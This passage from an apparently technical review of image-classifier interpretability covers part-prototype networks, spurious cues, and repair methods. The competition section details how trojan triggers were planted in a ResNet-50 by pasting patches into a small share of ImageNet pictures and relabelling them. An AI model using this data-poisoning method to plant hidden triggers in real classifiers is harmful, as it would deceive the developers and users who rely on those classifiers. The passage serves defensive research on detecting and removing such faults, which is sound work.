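| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Only half the species differ between the two test sets, so accuracy on those species must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points. The network had learned a spurious correlation between compression and certain species. Its explanations showed heads and wings matching other heads and wings, and nothing in them pointed to the compression. Even when a patch shows a compressed head, a person notices only the head. The scanner differences in the breast MRI study described at the start posed the same problem.

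Randomly compressing half of the images during training largely removed compression's effect on accuracy, which was between 74.6% and 77.7% on both test sets. Similarity scores also became more stable, though not completely stable. This remedy works only if the developer already suspects that compression is a problem.

Nauta's PIP-Net (2023) is designed to bring the network's measure of similarity closer to people's. This is motivated by a problem with ProtoPNet, whose losses reward patches of the same class for sharing a prototype even if they look different. In a toy example, children in a cartoon are happy whenever there is a sun or a dog. A network trained to give pictures of one class the same prototypes might learn a single prototype for the sun and the dog, much like a polysemantic neuron.

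PIP-Net therefore first learns prototypes without using the labels. It makes two altered versions of each photograph, changed in ways that people would still recognise, and learns to assign the same patch in both versions to the same prototype. Softmax turns each patch into a list of probabilities, one per prototype. If **z**′ and **z**″ are the lists for the two versions, the loss is

−log(**z**′ · **z**″), averaged over all patches

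With three prototypes, the lists (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) have a dot product of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. If the second list were (0.1, 0.9, 0), the dot product would be 0.18 and the loss 1.71. The network could reduce this loss to zero by assigning every patch to the same prototype, so a second loss requires each prototype to appear in every batch of photographs.

After this stage, PIP-Net learns to classify images while continuing to adjust the prototypes. To score a class, it multiplies each prototype's presence, a value between 0 and 1, by a weight that is never negative, then adds the results. Most weights end up at zero. If a photograph contains none of the prototypes, every score stays near zero and the network can return no class, whereas ProtoPNet's softmax always divides 100% of the probability among the species. Nauta tested this with a network trained on cats and dogs.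 With thresholds that accepted 95% of pet photographs, the network also accepted 12.9% of bird photographs and 0.9% of car photographs.

On birds, PIP-Net with a ConvNeXt reached 84.3% accuracy with about 495 prototypes. A typical prediction used four of them for the chosen species. To check whether prototypes correspond to recognisable parts, Nauta took the ten best-matching patches for each prototype and measured how often they contained the same annotated part of the bird. This measure, called purity, was 0.46 for ProtoPNet and 0.65 for PIP-Net when both used a ResNet. PIP-Net reached 0.93 with a ConvNeXt, but there was no ConvNeXt version of ProtoPNet for comparison, so much of the improvement may come from the convolutional network.

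Purity is an imperfect measure of clarity. Nauta points out that a prototype for anything bright blue would score badly, even though people would understand it immediately. Purity also doesn't measure the effects of noise or compression, because the test uses ordinary photographs.

### Colour, shape or texture

Even when two patches look alike, the viewer may not know which shared property the network relied on. A patch showing a pelican's beak could stand for the beak's colour, its shape or the white neck beside it. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) tested which properties mattered by altering a photograph one property at a time. They shifted the hue, lowered the saturation or contrast, warped the shapes with a wave, or smoothed away fine texture. They set the strength of each change so that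 all five moved the network's internal vectors equally far on average.

If the prototype's similarity is *g* for the original photograph and *ĝ* for the altered one, the importance of the property in that photograph is *g* − *ĝ*. The importance for the prototype in general is a weighted average over the training photographs:

importance = Σ *g*(*g* − *ĝ*) / Σ *g*

For example, suppose a hue change lowers the similarity from 4.0 to 1.5 in one photograph and from 1.0 to 0.9 in another. The average drop, weighted by the original similarity, is (4.0 × 2.5 + 1.0 × 0.1) / 5.0 = 2.02, while a plain average would be 1.3. The weighting reduces the influence of the second photograph, which probably doesn't contain the part.

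Some prototypes depended on unexpected features. One showed red webbed feet, which a person might take to be about the webbing, but hue mattered far more than shape. Another showed a red eye, but hue mattered little, and the best-matching photographs of other species had light and dark stripes around the eye. Nauta and colleagues also found 63 pairs of identical prototypes within species. ProtoPNet's clustering loss allows these duplicates because it requires only that each photograph be close to at least one prototype.

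Their check on the method's reliability is confusing. They conclude that importances computed from training and test photographs don't differ significantly, but report tiny *p*-values, which would normally indicate a significant difference. The photographs of other species are better evidence. Changing one property can also affect another; for example, smoothing the texture may blur a shape.

ProtoConcepts answers the ambiguity by showing several patches for each prototype. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, replaced the single vector with a ball around a centre. The similarity becomes

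min( log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*)), log((*r* + 1) / (*r* + *ε*)) )

where *d*² is now the squared distance to the centre and *r* sets the size of the ball. With *r* = 0.1, patches at squared distances of 0.02 and 0.08 both score 2.40. The network treats all patches inside the ball alike, so it can display any of them as the prototype, and it no longer needs projection. If every patch shows a different bird with the same shade of blue, the viewer can guess that colour is what they share.

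Switching to balls barely changed ProtoPNet's accuracy on a DenseNet-161, which rose from 80.1% to 80.7%. A ball that is too small may contain no training patch. When Ma and colleagues lowered the initial radius from 4.5 to 4.0 in another model, the number of usable prototypes fell from 188 to about 61, and accuracy fell from 85.2% to 81.5%.

They then ran a version of the HIVE test, asking people which of the network's top two species it had predicted, so guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 62.1% with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, a significant difference (*p* = 0.003). About 50 people took each survey, but the questions covered only ten randomly chosen photographs, so the result might change with other birds. When shown several patches, viewers also have to work out what the patches have in common.

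LucidPPN separates colour from everything else inside the network. Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2025), in *LucidPPN*, built it from two branches. One sees the photograph in shades of grey, so it can use only shape and texture. The other sees a shrunken colour version one pixel at a time, so it can't recognise shapes. At each position, the network multiplies the two branches' scores for a prototype, then keeps the highest product, and averages these over the prototypes of a species. In one example, a lazuli bunting had these scores:

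| Prototype | Shape and texture | Colour | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Second | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| **Average** | | | **0.86** |

A separate network divides each bird into parts during training so that a given prototype number refers to the same part in every species, which makes species easier to compare.

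Pach and colleagues checked the separation by changing the hues in the bird photographs without altering their brightness:

| Network | Original photographs | Changed hues |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| LucidPPN's greyscale branch alone | 80.3% | 80.3% |

PIP-Net's drop of almost 31 points means that many of its prototypes depend heavily on colour. Their high purity had not revealed this, because a prototype can match heads consistently and still respond mostly to their colour.

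In another two-choice test, with 30 people per method, participants scored 67.9% with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net (*p* = 0.044). Pach and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the division into parts. Separating colour probably wasn't the reason, since a version with a single branch that uses colour, trained with the same parts, scored 69.9%. Separating colour also lowered accuracy on birds by about five points, from 86.6% with the single branch to 81.5%.

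In a third, more direct test of the separation, forty people rated how much colour had influenced predictions. They were right 60.9% of the time when they saw the scores for colour and for shape and texture, and 49.5% of the time without them, which is no better than guessing. LucidPPN therefore gives people information that the patches alone don't, but they often misjudge colour's role even with the scores. LucidPPN also can't separate shape from texture.

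### Where in the picture the evidence lies

ProtoPNet may also mark the wrong part of the photograph. Its feature map has 7 by 7 positions, so each one corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph. The program enlarges this map to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of pixels. The rectangle therefore covers at least 2,509 pixels, or about 50 by 50, even if a much smaller detail determined the match. Each position's vector can also depend on pixels far outside its square, because convolutional layers widen the area it draws on.

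*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of prototypes that are hard to interpret. A rusty blackbird prototype appeared to show the neck, but in the best-matching test photographs the marked area moved between eyes, beak and neck. In a network trained on 30 ImageNet classes, a prototype of a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles. That network was 97.0% accurate, so high accuracy didn't guarantee interpretable prototypes. The paper also reports a user study in which people considered many of the prototypes unhelpful.

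A proposed remedy, Prototypical Relevance Propagation, traces a prototype's score back through the network to individual pixels instead of enlarging the map. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found its heat maps more precise but not always easier to understand. For a red-breasted merganser, the heat map highlighted the beak, although the displayed prototype showed the back of the head. The beak may have contributed to the score, in which case the displayed patch was misleading rather than the heat map.

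*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a review of part-prototype models, describes a benchmark for this problem. The benchmark alters the background outside the marked area and measures how much the prototype's score changes. If the evidence lay inside the area, the score should stay almost the same. One remedy listed in the review is to train the network to represent the matched area the same way whether the rest of the photograph is visible or masked. PIP-Net reduces one source of error by using a finer grid, with 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 positions, but the network's output at a position can still depend on pixels outside that position's square.

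### Where part-prototype models stand

Elhadri and colleagues collected 53 papers on part-prototype models published between 2019 and 2025, 42 of them about images. The number published each year rose until 2023 and then fell. They suggest that gaps in their search may explain part of the decline, and that researchers may also have stalled because the open problems are hard and the way forward is unclear. They conclude that the models are still less likely to be used than ordinary networks.

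Several of the problems they list concern the prototypes. Nobody knows how to choose the right number of prototypes, since a small set is easier to read but a larger one can give each prototype a clearer meaning. Training the same model twice can also produce different prototypes, so an explanation may partly reflect the random initialisation. Researchers have no agreed way to measure the quality of explanations, and they rarely test explanations with specialists on real tasks because of the cost.

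Transformers have not removed these problems. Nauta mentions ProtoPFormer, which adapts ProtoPNet to them, and the review describes ProtoViT, which breaks each prototype into smaller pieces that can shift position and discards the irrelevant ones. Most pretrained networks have learned from images of 224 by 224 pixels. Mammograms have millions of pixels and microscope slides can have billions, so shrinking them to fit these networks may erase the details a doctor looks for. ProDG avoids the loss of accuracy by keeping a pretrained classifier's predictions unchanged, but its prototypes play no part in the classification.

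Medical examples in the review also show the approach working as intended. A PIP-Net trained to detect fractures learned prototypes that match recognised fracture types. Another, trained to tell benign from malignant skin lesions, learned a prototype for the coloured patches that appear only in pictures of benign lesions. This is a spurious correlation, like the compression in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, but coloured patches are easy to see. Because the prototype is part of the classifier, a developer who notices the problem can remove that prototype.

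## Finding planted faults: the CNN interpretability competition

A developer who spots a coloured patch among a skin classifier's prototypes has found a real fault, but can't tell how many others the prototypes don't show, because nobody has a complete list of a trained network's faults. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by planting the faults themselves. They trained a network to give a wrong label whenever a certain trigger appears, which security researchers call a trojan or a backdoor. They then asked people to identify the trigger from each tool's output.

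Because the researchers know the trigger, they can mark an answer right or wrong without judging whether an explanation sounds plausible. Trojans also resemble the faults that developers most need help finding, since a test set exposes a trojan only if some of its images contain the trigger. Planting twelve trojans lowered the network's accuracy on clean validation photographs by only 2.9 percentage points.

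### How the faults got into the network

Casper and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for two more passes over ImageNet after altering a small share of the pictures. For a patch trojan, they pasted a small image at a random spot in one in every 3,000 pictures and changed those pictures' labels. They blurred the edges of the patch so that the network couldn't just learn to detect a sharp border. For a style trojan, they redrew whole pictures in the style of another image, such as one of jellybeans. For a natural-feature trojan, they changed only labels. For example, they used a separate detector to find pictures that already contained a fork, about one training picture in 1,500, and relabelled them "cicada".

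| Kind of trigger | Trigger and the wrong label it causes | How often it works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley (bullfrog), clownfish (albatross), green star (orangutan), strawberry (goose) | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar (vizsla), elephant skin (ice cream), jellybeans (ruler), wood grain (capuchin) | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Fork (cicada), apple (bucket), sandwich (cellphone), donut (spoonbill) | 31–43% |

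Half of the patches and styles work only on one class of picture. The green star, for example, makes the network label a wallet an "orangutan" but should not affect its labels for other objects, so the team also added stars to other pictures without changing their labels.

### What people could see with nine tools

The team first tried 16 heat-map methods on pictures that contained the trigger, which gave the methods an advantage. Most of the heat maps located the patch barely better than a simple edge detector.

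The main test covered nine tools that need no such pictures. Four are versions of feature visualisation. They use either the 2017 recipe's Fourier coordinates or a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, and they visualise either the logit of the wrong class or ten neurons that raise it. TABOR is a method from security research for reconstructing triggers. The other four look for a patch that changes the label when someone pastes it into a photograph. The simplest of these, the adversarial patch, minimises

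average of −log *p*ₖ(**x** with **δ** pasted in) + *λ*TV(**δ**)

where **δ** is the patch, *p*ₖ is the probability of the wrong class, and the average covers many photographs **x**, positions and small transformations. RFLA-Perturb optimises the internal activations of an image generator that draws the patch, and RFLA-Gen retrains the generator itself. SNAFUE starts from such synthetic patches and searches for natural images that activate the network similarly.

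For each tool, 100 people saw ten images per trigger and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each kind.

| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
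| Fourier, class logit | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| CPPN, class logit | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The 2017 recipe did no better than guessing. Drawing the same logits with a CPPN tripled the score, and for the smiley raised it from 12% to 97%. The logits evidently contained information that the Fourier images did not show.

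The averages hide wide variation from trigger to trigger. With RFLA-Perturb, 98% of people identified the fork, but with the closely related RFLA-Gen only 1% did. A score that far below chance means the images led people to a wrong option. Because of this variation, another dozen triggers of the same kinds could easily move RFLA-Perturb's average by about 7 points, and the order of the top four tools isn't reliable.

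Casper and colleagues conclude from the last row that developers should combine tools, although the gain over RFLA-Perturb alone is not statistically significant. But people would have done better, averaging about 72%, if they had seen only the best tool's images for each trigger. That figure is partly luck, since it takes the highest of nine scores each time, but people often did trust a worse image when they had a good one in front of them. For the strawberry trigger, people scored 69% with RFLA-Gen's images alone and 35% with the images from all the tools.

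How reliably a trigger fools the network doesn't predict whether people will find it. Style triggers worked almost every time, but people using the nine tools identified them only 14% of the time on average. Natural-feature triggers worked less than half the time and were the easiest to find with the best tools. A small synthesised picture can show a fork, but a style is spread over the whole image and has no outline to recognise. The comparison isn't strict, because people picked natural features from a list of words and the other two kinds of trigger from pictures.

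The team also tried replacing the participants with CLIP. Its average confidence in the right answer did not exceed 21% for any tool, so human surveys remained the better test.

### The entries that did best

The benchmark became a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. It ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and offered $4,000 for a new method that beat 49% under the same survey conditions. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks RFLA-Gen2, by Yun and colleagues, first with a new record, followed by FEUD, TextCAVs and Leap Labs' Prototype Generation. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes how each method works.

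RFLA-Gen2 retrains BigGAN, an image generator, to draw patches that make the network assign the wrong class to photographs containing them. Its loss also penalises patches that look like that class. If a network has learned to call forks cicadas, for example, a picture of a cicada would raise the "cicada" score without revealing anything about forks. Yun and colleagues ran the training several times and kept the patches that fooled the network most reliably. For natural features, they also compared the trojaned network with a clean one. Learning to call forks cicadas may make a network start confusing cicadas with things that look like forks, so they checked whether the network's label for each patch was among these newly confused classes.

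FEUD, from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, works in three stages. The first optimises a rough patch, again with a penalty for resembling the class, plus terms that smooth it and increase its contrast. A captioning program based on CLIP then describes the patch. Finally, a diffusion model redraws the patch from the rough image and the caption. The results were the most realistic of the competition, but the last stage has the usual weakness of generative priors. If the caption is wrong, the diffusion model will draw a convincing picture of the wrong thing. One of FEUD's developers calls it "still very experimental" in Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet the Trojan-Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision*.

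TextCAVs produces words instead of pictures. Nicolson trained a linear layer *h* to convert CLIP's embedding of a picture into the activations that the same picture causes in the network under study. CLIP places matching texts and pictures close together, so *h* can also convert a word. As Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, explain, the sensitivity of class *k* to a concept *c* is then

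sensitivity = **w**ₖ · *h*(CLIP(*c*))

where **w**ₖ holds the class's weights on the next-to-last layer. Testing another concept takes only another word. To find a trojan, Nicolson subtracted the sensitivities of a clean network. As an invented example for "cellphone", suppose "phone case" has a sensitivity of 2.0 in the trojaned network and 1.8 in the clean one, while "sandwich" has 1.1 and 0.2. "Phone case" leads the raw list, but "sandwich" has the larger difference, 0.9 against 0.2, so it moves to the top.

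### Why the class prototypes came last

Leap Labs' entry did worst in the survey of the four featured entries. Tagade and Rumbelow had already adapted their method for the competition by adding a reward for varied images and no longer maximising the logit directly, which tended to hide a trojan behind the stronger features the network had learned naturally. In their part of the competition report, they say the problem still showed in their results and may make prototypes hard to use for finding trojans at scale.

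A class's natural features can crowd out its trigger in a visualisation. Suppose a logit gives equal weight to *n* natural features and one trigger, and the total strength of the image is limited, as in Erhan and colleagues' original method. The image that maximises the logit then shows each feature at 1/√(*n* + 1) of that limit. The trigger appears at 0.71 with one natural feature and at 0.30 with ten.

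Each of the three entries that beat the prototypes had a way of removing the class's ordinary features, which probably explains part of the ranking. But removing them would be a disadvantage for faults that nobody planted. If networks trained on ImageNet all learn to associate gowns with faces, a clean network has the same fault, and subtracting its sensitivities removes the face from the list. A penalty for resembling photographs of gowns would suppress faces too. Prototype Generation keeps everything that raises the logit, so its poor result here doesn't show that it would do worse on the gown classifier.

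### Without the eight options

Real faults don't come with a list of candidates, and a vague red shape may suggest a strawberry only to someone who has just read "strawberry". Some correct answers are also lucky guesses. If people either recognise the trigger or guess at random among the eight options, a score of 49% means that about 42% recognised it, since 0.42 + 0.58/8 ≈ 0.49.

In the competition's other challenge, entrants had to identify the secret triggers of four more natural-feature trojans in the network. They had no answer list, but could use any method and had one guess for each trigger. The wrong guesses are in italics.

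| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | *Basket* | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | *Christmas tree* |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | *Barrel* | *White dog* | *Boxing gloves* |

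Fifteen correct answers out of twenty is an impressive result for open questions, particularly as the chair made the network misclassify images only 17.6% of the time. But four of the five entries came from the tools' own developers, and all the entrants had six months and access to the network. They could test a guess, such as a chair, by running pictures of chairs through the network.

Some of the answers marked wrong may describe the network correctly. Boxing gloves and punching bags often appear together, so the network may well rely on gloves to recognise punching bags. The organisers had to mark that guess wrong because it wasn't the fault they had planted. This kind of benchmark can count missed trojans, but its scoring gives no credit for finding a genuine fault that no one knew about.

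A program wrote FEUD's captions without seeing any answer options, so they offer another check. Moore and Shriver published one for each trigger. The captions name the clownfish, the green star, the fork and the donuts, and come close for the smiley ("a yellow object with a face on it") and the sandwich (a hamburger). The strawberry is described as a piece of fruit and the apple as a "blue and green object". None of the four styles can be recognised from its caption, and the one for wood grain describes birds on a branch. As open-ended answers, the captions would have been right or nearly right for about half the triggers.

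An earlier contest, CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), used neither an answer list nor human viewers. Entrants submitted reconstructed triggers, and a program compared them with the true ones. This measures how well a method recovers a trigger, but an accurate reconstruction may still mean nothing to a viewer.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs, because training tends to link trigger and label very strongly. The amount of altered data supports this. One picture in 1,500 comes to about 850 pictures in ImageNet, all with the same new label. A class has around 1,300 pictures of its own, so roughly two fifths of the training pictures labelled "cicada" were pictures with forks. By comparison, a whole bird feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird pictures.

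*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which uses trojans to test heat maps, shows how reliably a trigger can produce its planted label. Even when the trigger was blended into ImageNet pictures at 30% visibility, it produced that label 98.7% of the time.

Planted triggers also stand out because they look out of place. Anyone can see that a fork doesn't belong in a picture of a cicada, but a viewer may not think to report a face above a gown because it looks normal.

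Nicolson and colleagues tried a more natural fault in their TextCAVs paper. They trained a classifier on chest X-rays after removing every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. Every remaining patient with atelectasis had a device, so the classifier could learn to treat devices as a sign of the disease. The images and labels were unaltered, and a classifier might learn the same shortcut from a hospital's own selection of patients. The researchers then ranked 5,000 sentences from real medical reports by the classifier's sensitivity to them. For atelectasis, 44 of the top 50 sentences mentioned support devices, and only 2 related to the disease.

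This is better evidence for real use than the ImageNet trojans, since the fault is plausible and the tool had thousands of candidates instead of eight. It doesn't show whether users would find the fault, because the researchers knew what they had planted and labelled the sentences themselves. A classifier trained on the full data also had 13 device sentences in its top 50. Those could be noise or a milder version of the same shortcut, and we can't tell which from the list without knowing whether that classifier learned the shortcut.

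Synthetic data can supply ground truth for every feature at once. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2025) released Elements, a dataset of artificial images in which the links between concepts and classes are known. A tool's output for any concept can then be checked against those links, though artificial images lack the clutter that makes photographs hard to interpret.

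The competition also did not test for false alarms. Entrants knew that the network had been tampered with and which labels the triggers caused, whereas a developer inspecting a new classifier knows neither. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) reports that methods for reconstructing triggers often misidentify adversarial noise as a trojan and so flag clean networks. Its own method searches for triggers with a diffusion model instead of adjusting pixels, to make such noise less likely.

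It is difficult to decide what counts as a false alarm. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020, worked on detecting trojans in many kinds of model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that working backwards from a model to its trigger was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests. The programme also found "natural trojans", shortcuts that models learn from ordinary data and that an attacker could exploit like planted ones. If a detector flags an untampered classifier because grass makes it answer "cow", a benchmark counts the flag as a mistake, even though the classifier's developer would want to know about the shortcut.

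## Correcting a classifier after an explanation exposes a fault

A developer who learns that grass makes a classifier answer "cow" still has to repair the classifier and check that the repair worked. A full repair cycle has five steps:

1. Notice a suspicious feature in an explanation, such as a face in the prototype for "academic gown".
2. Turn it into a prediction, such as "the classifier will label a cap as a gown if a face is visible".
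3. Test the prediction on fresh photographs.
4. Change the training data or the network.
5. Repeat the test, and check that accuracy on ordinary photographs hasn't fallen.

A developer who skips step 3 may try to correct a dependence that exists only in the explanation. One who skips step 5 may not notice that the network has replaced one cue with another.

In the gown study, Tagade and Rumbelow carried out steps 1 to 3 but not the retraining they proposed. They argue that targeted data is better than simply adding more data, which may have the same bias, but this is untested without steps 4 and 5.

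### Looking for cues across ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, searched 232 ImageNet classes for spurious cues. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which reduces the noise in optimised pictures. For each class, they ranked the 2,048 neurons in the next-to-last layer by

importance = class's weight on the neuron × neuron's average activation

where the average covers the pictures that the network assigns to the class. They kept the top five. In the toy gown classifier, faces have a weight of 1, so an average face activation of 2 would give them an importance of 2.

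Five crowd workers judged each of the resulting 1,160 pairs of class and neuron. They saw the five training pictures that most activated the neuron, along with heat maps and altered copies that exaggerated the feature, and said whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority placed 160 features, across 93 classes, outside the main object. Fingers, for example, were a cue for "band aid". The altered copies helped when heat maps were ambiguous. One heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

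Singla and Feizi measured how much networks rely on these cues but did not try to correct the fault. They added noise either to the cue or to the object. For "drake", noise on any of the spurious features lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any feature of the duck lowered it by less than 5%. Across all classes, four standard networks were about equally sensitive to both kinds of noise. This indicates heavy reliance on context, but Neuhaus and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether a cue alone would trigger the label. Singla and Feizi also warn that their method may miss cues without a definite location in the image, such as race or gender.

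### Subtracting a cue from the score

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for combinations of neurons instead of single ones. For every training picture of a class, they multiplied each activation by the class's weight, which gives 2,048 contributions to the logit. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these contributions vary most from picture to picture. A bird feeder that appears in only some hummingbird pictures causes this kind of variation. The logit splits exactly into

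logit = *α*₁ + *α*₂ + … + constant

where each *α* is one component's contribution. For each component, the team synthesised an image by starting from plain grey and maximising *α*. If the image showed the cue without the object, and the network still confidently assigned it to the class, the cue was probably harmful.

A machine learning researcher inspected ten components per class, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, across 233 classes. They included graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus for "koala", the US flag for "flagpole" and storefronts for "bookshop".

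For the test on fresh images, Neuhaus and colleagues searched a collection of 9 million photographs. For each of 100 cues, they picked 75 photographs that showed the cue but not the object. They scored a classifier by its AUC, which is the probability that a random photograph of the class gets a higher class score than a random photograph of the cue alone. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.5.

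Their repair, SpuFix, removes whatever the spurious components add to the logit:

repaired logit = logit − Σ max(*α*, 0), summed over the spurious components

Suppose a photograph of a bee on a feeder gets a logit of 7 for "hummingbird", of which the feeder contributes 6, and a logit of 5 for "bee". SpuFix lowers the "hummingbird" logit to 1, so the answer becomes "bee". If a photograph of a real hummingbird at a feeder got a "hummingbird" logit of 13, SpuFix would lower it to 7, which is still higher than the logit for "bee".

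SpuFix needs no retraining or new labels. It transfers to another network by finding the direction in that network that correlates most strongly with each spurious component across the training images.

| Network | AUC before | AUC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used to find the cues | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
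| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |

The repair closed 36% of the gap to a perfect score on the original ResNet-50, but only 6% to 21% on the other three. The 36% may be an overestimate, because the team picked the test photographs partly by how large a contribution the spurious component made, and SpuFix removes exactly that contribution. The small loss of accuracy on the ResNet-50 is less worrying because the object isn't visible after cropping in some test pictures of classes such as "puck", so the network had been getting them right from the surroundings.

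Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended Singla and Feizi's search to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features in 357 of them. They then ranked the pictures within each class by how strongly the cues appear:

spuriosity = average of (activation − class mean) / class standard deviation

where the average covers the class's spurious neurons. If face activations for gowns have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, a gown on a hanger with no face scores −2 and a portrait with an activation of 4 scores +2. All 89 models that they tested were less accurate on pictures with low spuriosity, such as otters on land. Their repair retrains only the last layer, using pictures with low spuriosity. They report that it closes the gap at little cost to overall accuracy. The ranking also exposed a likely fault much like the one suspected in the gown classifier.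 In a dataset of celebrity portraits, the neurons used to recognise brown hair responded to faces with brown skin.

### Making part prototypes forget a cue

If a ProtoPNet's prototype for a seabird shows only waves, a user can reject it. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) introduced ProtoPDebug, a repair method based on this kind of feedback.

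Deleting the bad prototype often fails. Another prototype can learn the same cue if training continues, and the class may have nothing useful left if it stops, because a network tends to learn little else when one cue is enough to solve the training task. In one experiment, both prototypes of a class had learned the same cue. But deletion can work in other designs. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* reports that people corrected PIP-Net by switching off unwanted prototypes. PIP-Net first learns its prototypes without labels, so the remaining ones are probably more useful.

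ProtoPDebug works in rounds. For each prototype, the user sees the training pictures that match it best, with the matching area highlighted, and marks any area that shows a confounder (a spurious cue). The program cuts out that area, converts it to a vector and adds it to a list of forbidden patches, either for one class or for all. The user can also mark good patches to keep. The network then trains further to minimise

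ProtoPNet's own loss + *λ*₁Forget + *λ*₂Remember

Forget is the highest similarity between any prototype of a class and any of its forbidden patches, averaged over the classes. Remember is the negative of the lowest similarity between any prototype of a class and any patch to keep, also averaged over the classes. Both use ProtoPNet's similarity formula. A prototype at a squared distance of 0.02 from a forbidden patch of waves adds 3.93 to Forget before averaging, and moving it to a squared distance of 0.50 lowers this to 1.10. Since the forbidden patches stay on the list, another prototype that learned the waves would incur the same penalty.

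In the first test, Bontempelli and colleagues planted cues by pasting coloured squares into the training pictures of three out of five bird species, and left the test pictures clean. With one marked example per square, ProtoPDebug did as well as a ProtoPNet trained on clean pictures. An earlier method, IAIA-BL, requires people to mark the irrelevant pixels in each picture, and it did not match that performance even when every training picture was marked.

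The other two tests used cues that were already in the data. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's pictures that the network labels correctly and the share of its predictions for that class that are correct.

| Data | Who gave feedback | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five bird species with natural backgrounds | Ten lay people per round | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chest X-rays with and without COVID-19 | The researchers | 0.26 | 0.54 |

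In the first round on birds, participants flagged branches and sky. After the correction, the prototypes for one species moved to the sea and needed another correction, which is why step 5 matters. After two corrections, participants accepted all the prototypes, and the share of the prototypes' activation that fell on the bird had risen from 68% to 90%. The benefit was uneven, since two species gained 0.26 each and another gained 0.01. Bontempelli and colleagues chose the five species, out of 200, for which the network depended most on the background, so the average shows what the method can do in favourable cases.

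The correction roughly doubled the X-ray score, but from an extremely low starting point. The test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative X-rays. If the reported score averages the F1 of both classes, a program that labelled every X-ray positive would score 0.26, and one that labelled them at random would score about 0.49. The uncorrected network labelled far too many X-rays positive. The correction therefore turned a useless classifier into one slightly better than guessing. The researchers had marked only obvious confounders, such as areas outside the body, and they expect a medical expert's feedback to improve the classifier further.

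ProtoPDebug also depends on prototypes that people can judge. Elhadri and colleagues note that people find it difficult to correct a prototype that mixes several concepts. The bird study avoided this problem by asking participants only whether a patch showed part of the bird or almost only background. They took six seconds per picture and agreed 96% of the time. This question would not have exposed the fault in the networks that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained to rely on JPEG compression, because those networks' prototypes showed heads and wings.

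### Following prototypes through training

The repairs described so far require a person to decide which features are wrong. I2X, the method introduced in *Why Does It Look There?* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), finds problematic features automatically by tracking prototypes through training. It looks for features that lead the classifier to confuse two classes, so it addresses class entanglement more than spurious cues.

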